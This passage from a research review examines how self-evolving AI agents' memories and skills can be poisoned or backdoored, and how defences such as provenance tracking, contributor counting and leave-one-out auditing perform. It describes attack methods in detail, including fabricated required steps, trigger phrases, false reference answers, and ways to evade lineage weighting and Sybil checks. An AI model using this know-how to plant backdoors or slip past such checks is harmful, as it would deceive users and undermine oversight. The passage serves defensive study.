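Once the lesson was in memory, ordinary work did not remove it. After 50 harmless queries, the attack still succeeded on 72% of tool tasks. Skipping the written rule and showing the agent the planted cases as examples did not help much either. The attack's success rate fell to 47% in maths, 34% in medicine and 65% for tools, so the agent was drawing much the same conclusion from the cases alone. Wang and colleagues propose checking the lesson before the agent stores it, by searching for counterexamples or letting several agents debate it.

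### Using only verified successes

In *SkillPoison*, Zhang and colleagues did without the failure stories, since their attacker can only select genuine successes and comment on them.

One of their tasks is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. A shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. This correctly gives "The judge resigned" from "The judge resigned on Tuesday", but it also gives "The judge resigned" from "The lawyer who advised the judge resigned", which is wrong because the lawyer resigned. An attacker can collect many examples in which the shortcut gives the right answer, and every one of them will pass a check for correctness.

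Zhang and colleagues let the attacker supply 15 such successes, from which two systems, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, formed skills. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy on the sentence task fell from 94% to 24% on AutoSkill and from 92% to 13% on Trace2Skill. The attack success rate, which counts only errors that show signs of the shortcut, ranged from 18% to 96% across three tasks and the two systems. It was highest when the agent had to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases. GPT-5.5 was less affected than DeepSeek in four of the six combinations of task and system, with success rates between 17% and 52%.

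The fall to 13% overstates the damage to everyday work, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer to every test question on the sentence task. The attacker also chose all 15 records, so there was no ordinary experience to dilute them.

On this task, the attack needed the attached comments, which credit the shortcut with the success and explain what would have gone wrong without it. When Zhang and colleagues left the comments out, accuracy on AutoSkill was 96%, so the same genuine trajectories did no harm on their own. Removing only the explanation of what would have gone wrong cut the attack success rate from 74% to 1%. OEP also depends on imagined consequences. When Zhang and colleagues adapted it to their own setting, using only verified successes, it succeeded in 0% to 21% of cases, close to what OEP's correct solutions achieved without the imagined disasters.

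Correct trajectories alone therefore had only a weak poisoning effect in both studies, and a screen that removed commentary might have prevented most of the harm. But an attacker who controls which records an agent sees may not need commentary, since Pan and colleagues misled an agent just by reordering genuine records.

### Three records in thirty

Both attacks lead the agent to credit an outcome to the wrong cause. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, treat this as one of three conditions for poisoning a skill:

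- Inclusion: the planted records reach the model that writes the skills.
- Attribution: that model credits the planted behaviour with the outcome and judges it worth reusing.
- Realisation: the behaviour survives summarising and merging, and appears in the finished skill.

PoisonedEvolution is an attack on systems that learn from many users. The attacker is one of those users and can read the current skill, but not other users' records or the instructions for writing skills. The attacker takes one of their own completed sessions, keeps the task and outcome, and inserts a step at a plausible point. In the edited record, the work runs into a requirement, the inserted step meets it, and the task succeeds. For systems that learn from failures, the attacker makes it seem that the task failed because the step was missing. The attacker repeats the same step across records with different tasks and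 wording.

Each of these records describes a real task and its real outcome, but the attacker invented the requirement. The required step appears where routine housekeeping often does.

Chen and colleagues tested four kinds of behaviour: sending sensitive data to an outsider, deleting source files, changing where software packages come from, and switching off safety checks. They used harmless stand-ins, such as clearing a temporary folder. Their main target was SkillClaw, which pools sessions from many users. Each batch held 30 records of spreadsheet work, three of them planted. They used six models in turn to write the skill.

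The planted behaviour appeared in the new skill in 546 of 600 trials, or 91%. The rate was 70% with GPT-5.4 and 100% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-122B. GPT-5.4's rate varied by behaviour, and the change of package source appeared in only 7 of 25 trials.

Trace2Skill was harder to poison, with 369 successes in 600 trials (61.5%). It uses a separate analyst model to identify what the agent was missing in failed trajectories. Switching off a safety check seldom looks like what the agent needed in a failed spreadsheet task, and this behaviour succeeded in only 19% of trials. On SkillClaw it was the most successful of the four behaviours, at 97%. A defender who tunes a filter to the behaviours that succeed on one system could therefore miss the ones that succeed on another.

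Smaller runs of 25 trials each showed what the attack depends on:

| Change to the attack | Skills poisoned |
|---|---|
| One planted record in 30 | 5 of 25 |
| Two planted records in 30 | 21 of 25 |
| Three planted records in 30 | 25 of 25 |
| Step inserted at one point, with no link to the outcome | 8 of 25 |
| Step split across several records, with no clear role | 11 of 25 |
| Step presented as the cause of the outcome | 25 of 25 |

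### What the 91% leaves out

SkillClaw has two optional quality checks, one that evaluates incoming sessions and one that tests a new skill before publication. Chen and colleagues switched both off, so their experiment doesn't show whether the checks would have helped. They might not have helped much, because neither accounts for who contributed a record and the planted sessions ended in success.

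Chen and colleagues also measured only the text of the skills. They did not test whether an agent using the poisoned skills would carry out the planted step. The harmless stand-ins may also have made the text easier to accept, since a model that agrees to clear a temporary folder might well refuse to delete a user's files.

Zhang and colleagues' results with the same attack varied widely. In a pilot study, PoisonedEvolution produced no complete target behaviour in 18 attempts. In their main experiments on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the attacker supplied all the records, it succeeded in between 7% and 94% of cases, depending on the task and the system. The 91% figure is best read as a result for small additions to spreadsheet work on an unguarded SkillClaw.

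*SkillJack* (2026) tested a related attack on two other skill-forming systems. It found that extracting a skill obscures the malicious intent of the original record, which leaves less evidence for a screen that reads only finished skills. It also found that deleting the record does not undo a successful attack, because the skill keeps working.

### Repetition as evidence

A single planted record usually failed because SkillClaw is designed to favor patterns that recur, so that one user's odd habit does not become an instruction for everyone. Recurrence is normally a sign of a useful lesson, but an attacker can produce it by sending the same lesson three times.

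Requiring more repetition would cost honest users more than it costs the attacker. Suppose a system stores a lesson only if at least three records in a batch of 30 support it. An attacker with three records meets this requirement every time. A genuine lesson that comes up in 2% of tasks meets it with probability

$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{30}{i}(0.02)^i(0.98)^{30-i}\approx 2\%.$$

If one supporting record were enough, the probability would be about 45%, but the system would then learn from every accident and every planted record. The lessons lost to a stricter rule, such as how to get past an unusual build step, are often valuable because a capable model already knows how to do common tasks.

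Adding more honest data does not reliably solve the problem either. When Chen and colleagues put the three planted records in a batch of 100 instead of 30, the attack still worked in 22 of 25 trials. Adding ordinary cases was much more effective against OEP, probably because OEP teaches an odd alternative to the usual way of solving the task, and each ordinary case demonstrates the usual way. An honest spreadsheet session gives no evidence for or against clearing a temporary folder afterwards, so 97 of them provide no counterexample.

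Repetition can also get poisoned data past an anomaly screen, as it did in Koh and colleagues' experiments. A designer could instead reject patterns that recur suspiciously often, but the screen would then discard the lessons the system is meant to learn.

Searching for near-duplicates would catch only a careless attacker, since varied records make a planted lesson more convincing. On the sentence task, Zhang and colleagues' attack had no effect when they stopped arranging the records to support the shortcut across different task categories. Accuracy on AutoSkill was then 96%, the same as without the comments.

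Agents may themselves come to produce most of the examples that support a harmful rule. Chen and colleagues warn that a poisoned skill could shape later trajectories, which would then look like independent confirmation of the skill, though they did not measure this loop. Something similar happened in *EVOMAL*, where later agents retrieved skills that earlier agents had copied from a planted one.

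In some systems, a single example is enough to teach a harmful rule. When Noor and Jiang poisoned a defence that learns from the attacks it catches, the first episode had the full effect, and further episodes did not broaden the bad rule. That defence could not sensibly wait for repeated intrusions before learning from the first. Chen and colleagues suggest counting independent contributors instead of records, so the origin of the experience matters more than its appearance.

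### Rules that wait for a trigger

A bad rule that affects every task will eventually cause noticeably bad work, but a backdoor can stay hidden until its trigger appears.

Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, planted backdoors just by sending requests. Each request with the trigger includes four short examples that require an extra action when the trigger is present and forbid it when the trigger is absent. The request asks the agent to work out the rule and write it down before starting the task. The resulting trajectory contains the rule, the agent following it, and a normal solution to the task. The attacker also sends requests without the trigger so the system learns when to omit the extra action.

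The extra actions in the experiment were harmless, such as adding a reference number after an answer. An attack counted as successful only if the agent also completed the task correctly. Each batch contained 40 trajectories, half of them with the trigger. These are averages over search questions, questions about office documents, and spreadsheet tasks:

| Model | Accuracy without trigger, SkillOpt | Attack success, SkillOpt | Accuracy without trigger, Trace2Skill | Attack success, Trace2Skill |
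|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 44% | 46% | 46% | 51% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 57% | 67% | 53% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 71% | 51% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 70% | 57% | 71% |

On tasks without the trigger, Qwen's accuracy was three to five points lower after poisoning than after harmless learning, which an operator could easily overlook. When agents completed a triggered task correctly, they usually took the extra action too, so the success rates depend heavily on how hard the tasks were.

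The attack still succeeded 39% of the time when only five of the 40 trajectories had the trigger. Its success rate peaked at 52% with 20 triggered trajectories and fell to 38% when all 40 had the trigger. Clean examples helped the attacker, as they had in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Success dropped from 52% to 37% when the batch repeated a single task instead of using ten different ones.

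These trajectories look unusual because they contain worked examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, followed by a written rule for an action unrelated to the task. A filter on incoming trajectories would have plenty to detect, but Luo and colleagues did not test one. They did test safety-tuned versions of two models. The attack success rate fell from 54% to 43% on the smaller model and rose from 48% to 52% on the larger one.

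In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the design of the attack. Their attacker adds tasks that all contain the same extra instruction to the set an agent practises on, and a language model repeatedly revises that instruction. To find where each version fails, the attacker runs the whole learning process on a substitute agent and checks whether the rule got into a skill, whether the agent loaded that skill and followed the rule, and whether this had the intended effect.

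Knowing which step failed matters because a revision that helps at one step can hurt at another. In one run of a simpler method without this feedback, a revision raised how often the rule got into a skill from 40% to 80%, but the agent never loaded the skill that contained it. A measure like Chen and colleagues' would have counted that as an improvement. Lin and colleagues' method, BadEvolve, discards revisions that make matters worse and records them to avoid repeating them.

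They tested BadEvolve on Kimi-K2.5 with four learning systems and three benchmarks. When the goal was to add something to a correct answer, BadEvolve succeeded 79.6% of the time on average, and accuracy without the trigger fell by only 1.1 percentage points. Luo and colleagues' attack averaged 37.6% in the same tests. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the target uses. When the attacker used other models as the substitute, BadEvolve averaged a success rate of 84.6% in tests on two of the systems.

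The attacker needs a good deal of access. The 20 planted tasks were mixed with 40 or 50 clean ones, making up about 30% of the practice set. The attacker could also read the clean tasks and chose the reference answers for the planted ones. Lin and colleagues tested no defences, and a filter applied to the planted tasks might have detected the extra instruction.

Controlling the reference answers matters most when the attacker wants the agent to answer wrongly. The attacker gives each planted task a false reference answer, so the learning system records the corrupted solution as a success. Any screen that relies on this verdict will treat the trajectory as a good example. The final instruction presented the corruption as a normal step in the solution, and the system wrote it into the skill that way.

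In tests on questions about Wikipedia tables, the trigger then turned 80% of Kimi-K2.5's correct answers into wrong ones, and 54% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Without the trigger, Claude answered 86.8% of the questions correctly, the same rate as after learning from clean tasks alone.

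## Is it safer to check where experience came from than how it looks?

In most of these attacks, the attacker controlled the features that a content screen would read. An attacker can reword a note as often as necessary, but can't so easily change its source, such as a stranger's web page. If the defender records the source when the text arrives, somewhere the attacker can't write, rewording the note won't change that record. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a planted entry that sounded confident earned a high trust score when the memory system inferred trust from the text, while a score capped by the entry's source resisted the poisoning.

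Knowing the source would help a defender judge the planted note about upstream tests. A genuine note of this kind would normally come from a maintainer or the build server. If a record showed that the agent wrote the planted note after reviewing a stranger's pull request, the defender would have a reason to doubt it, even though its wording gives none.

### From learned behaviour to enforced rules

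Defenders of ordinary programs made a similar change. Stide and its successors modelled a program's normal behaviour, which attackers then imitated. Control-flow integrity, introduced in 2005, relies on the program's code instead. Before the program runs, a tool analyses the code and lists the places to which each jump or return may lead. Added checks then stop the program if it goes anywhere else. An attacker can't add to the list by imitating normal activity, and a rare but legitimate action raises no false alarm.

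Data-only attacks, which change the values a program works with but not its jumps, remained possible. For example, a file server may keep the current user's identity in memory and check it before opening a protected file. An attacker who replaces that identity with the administrator's can read the file even though the server follows only permitted paths.

Rules about where experience came from have a similar gap. They can stop a stranger's text from authorising a payment, but the text may still change what the agent believes.

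### How MemLineage follows a note

Ouyang and Hou (2026) built *MemLineage*, a memory system that records where each entry came from and what the agent derived it from. Suppose the coding agent reads a stranger's pull request and stores a passage from it. MemLineage creates a record containing the text, its writer, the time and a trust label from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). A signature made with the writer's private key covers the whole record, so changing any part of it, including the label, invalidates the signature. MemLineage also adds every record to a log from which nobody can delete an entry undetected.

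Signatures alone are not enough, because the agent signs its own summaries. If it later writes a note based on the passage, the note carries a valid signature whatever the passage said. MemLineage therefore links each new entry to its parents, the entries the agent had in front of it at the time. Each link has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the new text. The new entry $c$ takes the least trusted label among its strongly linked parents $p$:

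$$\text{label}(c)=\max_{p:\;w(p,c)>\tau}\text{label}(p),$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. A note based on the pull request gets the label 3, and so does a summary of that note.

The last component is a gate on sensitive actions, such as sending money or running code. The agent is allowed to use an external entry to answer a question. If an argument of a sensitive call depends on such an entry, the gate can block the call, prompt the user, or replace the argument with one from a trusted source, such as the account number on a genuine bill.

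### What MemLineage stopped

Ouyang and Hou first ran scripted attacks without a live language model:

| Defence | Planted backdoor | Planted experience | Poison that the agent rewrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Each result is one scripted case with a fixed outcome, so the table tests the logic of the design but gives little evidence of how often it would work. In a live test, a model summarised an external document into memory and could act on the summary in a later session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model sent it, although 20 trials can't rule out a failure rate as high as 16%.

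MemLineage allowed all four harmless scripted workflows, two of which answered questions from external documents. A harder test had 13 sensitive tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material. The agent completed none of them when a gate treated the whole mixture as untrusted, but completed nine when a gate checked each argument separately, which also blocked the attacker's value in all 13.

Ouyang and Hou also tried six banking tasks with an agent set up to trust whatever its tools returned. The attack succeeded in all six without a defence and in none with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the user's tasks without a defence, two when the gate refused suspicious calls, and four when the gate could replace bad arguments.

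MemLineage adds little computing time. Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries takes 0.7 milliseconds, while a call to a large language model usually takes at least 100. If a language model estimates the weights, MemLineage also needs an extra model call for each stored entry, which these figures exclude. The main scripted tests didn't need that call because every parent was given a weight of 1.

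Estimated weights also create a way around the defence. Suppose a judge model gives the first link a weight of 0.9, and each further rewrite has 70% of the weight before it. The fifth link then has a weight of

$$0.9\times 0.7^4\approx 0.22.$$

With a threshold of 0.3, MemLineage ignores that link, which leaves the entry with no strong parents. MemLineage treats such entries as trusted, so poison that survives five rewrites is no longer marked as untrusted.

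Ouyang and Hou confirmed this evasion and two others, one in which the system never records the parent and one in which harmless parents dilute its weight. Stricter settings stopped all three, but one of them also blocked a legitimate reminder that came directly from the user. Giving every parent full weight prevents dilution, but then every note the agent writes while even one external page is in view can get a warning label.

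The note about upstream tests might get past the gate even if it is labeled correctly, because the gate checks the memories that a call's arguments draw on. A merge command names a pull request, and no part of that name comes from the note. The note only leads the agent to skip a step, much as a data-only attack changes a decision without changing the permitted path.

### When a lesson becomes a skill

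CaMeL, a design from 2025, protects an agent during a single task. One language model plans the task from the user's request without seeing untrusted material. Another reads that material but can't call tools. The system labels each value with its source and checks the labels against a policy before every tool call. A planted sentence in an email can't add a step to the plan, and it can supply a tool's argument only where the policy allows it. Fides, a related design, also tracks labels through a task and refuses tool calls that break its policy.

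This protection assumes that the agent's own instructions are sound. Ouyang and Hou point out that Fides discards its labels at the end of each run, so a lesson saved for later has no label. Chen and colleagues, who developed the PoisonedEvolution attack on skills, argue that CaMeL would treat a planted behaviour as a trusted instruction once it is part of a skill. CaMeL would then be keeping untrusted data away from a plan that is itself poisoned.

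In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often consolidation hides a source. In one of their examples, a web page recommends resuming a workflow, and the agent's memory later describes it as the user's own. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-3B gave external content this kind of false standing in 99% of cases. Only 8% of cases led to an unauthorised action, so a test that counted only successful attacks would have missed most of these cases.

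Xu and colleagues keep the source label in a field that the summarising model can't write to. Each claim in a summary gets no more authority than its least trusted source, unless the user has confirmed it. Mentioning the sources in the summary's text didn't stop attacks. In 30 invented attacks on Qwen2.5-3B's memories, the success rate was 97% with those summaries and 87% with ordinary ones. When the system enforced the separate labels before every risky call, no attack succeeded, and all 12 user-confirmed actions still went through. The models were small and old, but the enforcement doesn't depend on how well the model behaves.

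*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that skills need the same treatment, with each version traced back to its original sources, because a skill's current name or author doesn't show that its behaviour is legitimate. Tracing sources is harder for a skill than for a single note. If a model condenses 30 trajectories into a skill, the system has to decide which of them each rule depends on. If it treats every rule as depending on all 30, a visit to a public web page in one trajectory makes the whole skill untrusted.

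### Forged labels and captured sources

FARMA's forged records passed a provenance check because Karamchandani and colleagues let the attacker label them as the agent's own verified work. If the platform assigns the labels instead, the attacker has to steal a key, break into the platform or take over a trusted source, which is much harder than rewording a note. The watermark in Gowda's combined defence likewise helps only while attackers can't get it onto their own entries.

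Xu and colleagues tested the system with wrong or missing labels. Forging 10% of the user confirmations let 8.8% of attacks through, and understating the risk of 10% of the actions let 11.2% through. When 20% of the source labels were missing, the system did not guess them. No attack succeeded, but the system allowed only 81% of legitimate actions.

One way to limit the damage from a captured source is to require a second one. In the system that Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes, an account number from an outsider can't direct a payment unless two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact payment. Louck then assumed that the attacker had captured some of those sources:

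| Captured sources | Confirmations required | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent sources | 2 | 67% |
| Two with a shared owner, counted separately | 2 | 67% |
| Two with a shared owner, counted as one | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent sources | 3 | 0% |

A source can also pass on poison without being compromised itself. A search tool may work as intended and have a valid signature, but anyone can write the pages it returns. Louck tested a simplified lineage defence, intended to resemble MemLineage, that trusted whatever such a tool returned. It failed in 74% of these cases, even when it refused every action whose origin was unclear. Louck's own system treats a tool's output as untrusted if the input was untrusted. In tests on eight models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1, no planted entry caused a sensitive action. This result follows almost directly from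 the rule if every label is correct, so the difficult part is getting the labels right.

### Three independent contributors

An attacker with an ordinary account doesn't have to forge anything. The trajectories in *SkillPoison* recorded real successes, and every signature on them would have been valid. Chen and colleagues point out that provenance can be authentic without being trustworthy.

Their own defence counts contributors before a lesson becomes a skill, requiring support from at least three users and three clusters (groups of records that may share an operator or a template). It also rejects a lesson if one contributor supplies most of the support, and marks it down if the supporting texts are too similar. The attack poisoned the skill in all 25 trials without the check and never with it. However, all the planted records in this test came from one cluster, and the system already had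 information on which records supported the same lesson.

Chen and colleagues tested the check on only one harmless lesson, which was supported by five varied sessions, and the check accepted it. One case provides almost no evidence about the false positive rate.

The attack used three records. If the attacker sent them from three accounts that seemed unrelated and varied the wording, the records would probably pass. The attacker would need only two more accounts and some effort to make them look separate. According to *Deliberative Curation* (2026), creating another agent identity costs almost nothing, and a waiting period does little to stop a patient attacker. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly 90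 agents per person. Getting three accounts is much harder in a company that gives each employee only one.

The check also delays learning from honest users, because a rare lesson seldom gets three supporting records in a batch of 30. For a lesson that comes up in 2% of tasks, counting over ten batches instead of one would raise the chance of getting at least three from about 2% to about 94%, assuming that each record came from a different user. But an attacker could also use the extra time to send the records weeks apart.

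### Honest users who read the same page

Instead of creating accounts, an attacker can plant advice on a web page that many people's agents will read. Each agent then stores a trajectory influenced by the page. The users are independent, but a check that counts them would count one planted page several times. *SkillJack* cites an earlier attack, eTAMP, that contaminated stored trajectories only through what the agent saw in its environment.

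Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, explains why the reports themselves can't reveal the mistake. Suppose two reports agree on a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely beforehand, and each report is right 70% of the time. If they are independent, the chance that their answer is right is

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}\approx 84\%.$$

If the second report copies the first, the chance is still 70%. The reports look the same whether or not the second is a copy, so a rule based only on the reports can't be right in both cases.

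Bara then asked a small language model to estimate invented companies' revenues from short memos. A statistical method combined the estimates as though they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained the true revenue 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the range was far too narrow and contained it only 26% of the time. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, the figure was 93%.

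Grouping reports by similar text did not solve the problem. A program that did this responded strongly to changes in wording but hardly at all to a fourfold change in the number of separate memos.

A memory system should therefore count original sources as well as users. To do this, it has to record what each agent read and which parts influenced the lesson. A planted page then counts once, however many agents read it, so the attacker needs several pages that seem unrelated. Planting several takes more effort than planting one, though probably not much more if the agents read sites that anyone can edit. Bara also warns that two sources with no recorded connection may still have a common origin.

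### When the agent confirms the rule itself

The agent's own later runs can also make a poisoned skill look better supported, without further effort from the attacker. Suppose three planted records produce a skill, and the agent then uses it in 100 successful tasks. The store now holds 103 records that contain the planted step, but 100 of them contain it only because of the first three.

If the system records which version of a skill the agent loaded for each task, it can leave those 100 records out of the count. Chen and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, keeping this kind of lineage and also testing what happens without the skill. Some test of this kind is necessary because leaving out those records would also prevent a good skill from gaining support through its own use.

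### What an agent loses by ignoring outsiders

The simplest rule would be to learn only from trusted sources. Karunanidhi, who develops the memory system Aegis, used it to measure the possible drawbacks of this rule. Aegis ranks memories by their similarity to the question and adds a bonus for trusted sources. At the default setting, the bonus made almost no difference against the false memories described earlier, because it could offset only about half of their advantage in similarity.

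A larger bonus raised the accuracy of the agent's answers under attack from 30% to 48%. But when Karunanidhi labelled the memories containing the true answers as untrusted, accuracy fell from 86% to 4% even without an attack. Aegis didn't retrieve any of those memories for any of the 120 questions. The agent usually said that it didn't know instead of giving a wrong answer.

The drawback depends on where the useful information comes from. In another test, about a fifth of the memories came from untrusted sources, but all the answers were in trusted ones. The larger bonus raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%, partly by removing irrelevant material. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many untrusted memories the agent can retrieve at once, which would still let some through, but has not tested this.

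MemLineage and Louck's system give up less because they restrict actions but still let the agent recall what outsiders wrote. In Louck's tests, attacks still failed when trusted sources couldn't be used to confirm outside information, but the agents completed 77% of legitimate tasks instead of 96%. Louck's guarantee doesn't cover ordinary answers, which a false memory can still distort.

None of these studies measured how much less an agent would learn if it formed skills only from trusted experience. For a coding agent, the loss could be large, since much of what it must learn about libraries and error messages comes from documentation and code written by outsiders. A team could let the agent learn from this material and still require a test result from the build server before every merge. That rule would keep the note about upstream tests from working, no matter who wrote it, but the team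 would need a similar rule for every other check the agent might learn to skip.

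## Can experience be judged by what it does to the agent?

The planted note about upstream tests does harm only if the agent skips tests it would otherwise have run. Any other planted experience must also change the agent's behaviour to be useful to an attacker. A defender could therefore ignore an entry's wording and origin and compare how the agent behaves on the same task with and without it. An attacker could pass this test by rewording the entry until it had no effect, but then the attack would fail.

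Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a defence for spam filters, used the same idea. It measured how training on each new email affected the filter and discarded emails that made it much worse. If an agent looks things up in memory, the defender can test an entry's effect without retraining, by removing the entry and running the task again.

### Removing one entry at a time

The usual name for this comparison is leave-one-out attribution. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, define it for a language model that receives an instruction $I$ and a set of texts $T$, and produces an output $O$. The score of one text $T_i$ is

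$$s_i = p(O \mid I, T) - p(O \mid I, T\setminus\{T_i\}),$$

which is how much less likely the output becomes when that text is missing.

For the coding agent, let $O$ be merging a library update without running the tests. Suppose the agent retrieves three notes, with these invented probabilities:

| Notes in front of the agent | Chance of merging untested | Score of the missing note |
|---|---|---|
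| All three | 90% | |
| Without the planted note | 5% | 0.85 |
| Without a note that the test suite is slow | 84% | 0.06 |
| Without a note on commit messages | 90% | 0 |

The planted note stands out despite its ordinary wording. But the score measures influence, not harm. If the upstream project really had run the tests, an honest note saying so would also score 0.85, and the agent would be right to follow it. So the defender still has to decide whether the change in behaviour is bad.

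Now suppose the attacker plants two such notes. The chance of an untested merge is 5% with neither note, 90% with either one alone, and 92% with both. Removing one of the two lowers the chance by only two points, so each planted note scores 0.02, less than the honest note about the slow test suite.

Shapley values solve this problem by averaging a text's effect over every order in which the texts could be added. With two planted notes there are two orders, so each note scores

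$$\tfrac12\bigl[(0.90-0.05)+(0.92-0.90)\bigr]=0.435.$$

The two scores add up to 0.87, the whole effect of the planted notes. An exact calculation is slow because it has to try every combination of texts, and 20 texts have more than a million combinations. TracLLM saves work by testing groups of texts and discarding the groups that matter least. It found 89% of the texts planted by the PoisonedRAG attack in one set of questions. Even so, *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that TracLLM needs hundreds of seconds to trace one response.

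An attacker may not need to plant the second copy, because agents sometimes copy poison into other entries themselves, as they did in *MemoryDojo*. Removing the original may then have no effect on the agent's behavior.

### Looking for the cause after something has gone wrong

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, use leave-one-out attribution to investigate harm that someone has already noticed. The auditor removes each memory that the agent retrieved, one at a time, and replays the task. If $h$ is 1 for a harmful result and 0 for a harmless one, a memory's influence in that case is

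$$h(\text{original result}) - h(\text{result without the memory}).$$

MemAudit sums these influence scores across all the harmful cases. It also gives every memory an anomaly score, which is high if the memory contradicts others on similar subjects. A small language model, DeBERTa-v3, detects the contradictions. The final ranking weights influence at 60% and anomaly at 40%, and the auditor deletes the top-ranked memories.

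Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against MINJA on two tasks. In one, the attack changed the answers to multiple-choice questions that contained a certain word, and 20% of the memories were poisoned. In the other, it steered a shopping agent to a particular product, with 15% poisoned. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

| Task and model | Before the audit | Influence only | Anomaly only | Both |
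|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 34% | 32% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83% | 48% | 47% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 46% | 45% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 46% | 50% | 0% |

Deleting the same number of memories at random made almost no difference, so the ranking clearly identified memories that mattered to the attack. But the perfect scores depend on giving influence a 60% weight. At 40% or 80%, the attack still succeeded in 19% to 40% of cases, and Tan and colleagues don't mention choosing the weight on separate data. They also give no false positive rate, so it is unclear how many harmless memories the audit deleted.

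The auditor also had more help than a real investigator would. Tan and colleagues say it doesn't know the attacker's objective, but their harm score for shopping counts only purchases of the attacker's chosen product. Someone investigating a customer's complaint would first have to work out which purchases were suspicious.

MemAudit failed abruptly as the share of poisoned memories rose. With 25% of the memories poisoned, the attack on question answering still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time after the audit. With 24% poisoned, the shopping attack succeeded at least 80% of the time. Tan and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When several poisoned memories support the same harmful result, removing one doesn't change the result, so that memory's influence score is zero. The poisoned memories also agree with each other, which makes them look less anomalous.

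The share of poison in the whole store does not reliably predict when this will happen. In one test of the MAFIA attack, poisoned records made up a tiny part of the store but usually most of what the agent retrieved. MemAudit might fail under those conditions too, although nobody has tried it. Tan and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the audit, and such an attacker would have an obvious reason to plant duplicates.

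### Predicting a memory's effect while the agent runs

An audit comes too late if the agent has already sent the money. Replaying every task before each action would be too slow, so *DriftGuard* does the replays in advance and trains a model to predict their results.

During preparation, the system pauses an agent just before an action and continues the task twice, once with the original memories and once after GPT-5.6 Sol has rewritten one of them to remove anything that looks harmful while keeping the useful facts. The system then records whether the rewrite changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, stopped a policy violation, or allowed a failed task to succeed. It repeats each comparison three times and takes a majority vote. With four retrieved memories, this requires 12 altered continuations for every action.

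A version of Qwen2.5-7B then learns to predict the four answers from what is available before the action, which is the user's request, the steps so far and the retrieved memories. While the agent is working, DriftGuard takes the highest of the four predictions for each memory. If that prediction reaches a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent sees it.

The table shows detection rates at a 10% false positive rate for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5, the strongest alternative, ranked the same memories after seeing a few examples. The last column follows from the other figures by Bayes' theorem.

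| Attack data | Memories that changed behaviour | Detected by Claude Opus 5 | Detected by DriftGuard | DriftGuard's alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 53% | 67% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 56% | 73% | 46% |
| MPBench (six kinds of attack) | 4.1% | 40% | 55% | 19% |

False alarms do less harm in DriftGuard than in most detectors because it rewrites a suspect memory instead of deleting it. In tests on three benchmarks, attacks succeeded in 20% to 77% of tasks without a defence, 7% to 14% with A-MemGuard, which compares retrieved memories with each other, and 3% to 6% with the complete DriftGuard defence. Agents also completed more of their legitimate tasks with DriftGuard. Under the attack that A-MemGuard handled worst, which used forged past successes, task completion rose from 38% without a defence to 75% with DriftGuard.

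DriftGuard added 1.5 seconds per task, most of it spent rewriting memories. A-MemGuard added 6.2 seconds, and direct replay took about 20 times as long as DriftGuard.

These are strong results, but two parts of the method still depend on reading text. During preparation, GPT-5.6 Sol has to identify potentially harmful content in a memory before removing it. It might fail to flag the claim in the note about upstream tests, and the replay would then show no effect. While the agent is running, DriftGuard makes a prediction from text, although it has learned from behaviour and also takes the task as input. An attacker could look for wording that changes the agent's behaviour but gets a low predicted score, much as Carlini and Wagner searched for images that fooled both a classifier and its detector. *DriftGuard* does not test this kind of attack.

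The preparation also changes only one memory at a time, so the training data misses combined effects. If two planted notes have the same effect, the replays may label both harmless.

### Trying a rule on other tasks

A defender can use the same idea to test a lesson before the agent adopts it. The test needs tasks other than the original ones, because some rules, like the shortcuts in Zhang and colleagues' poisoned skills, fail only on other tasks.

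Wang and colleagues tested the two checks they propose against their OEP attack, a search for a wider range of cases and a debate between independent agents. These are the attack success rates with GPT-4o:

| Check before storing the lesson | Maths | Medicine | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 52% | 72% |
| Search for wider cases | 37% | 27% | 46% |
| Debate between agents | 29% | 21% | 31% |

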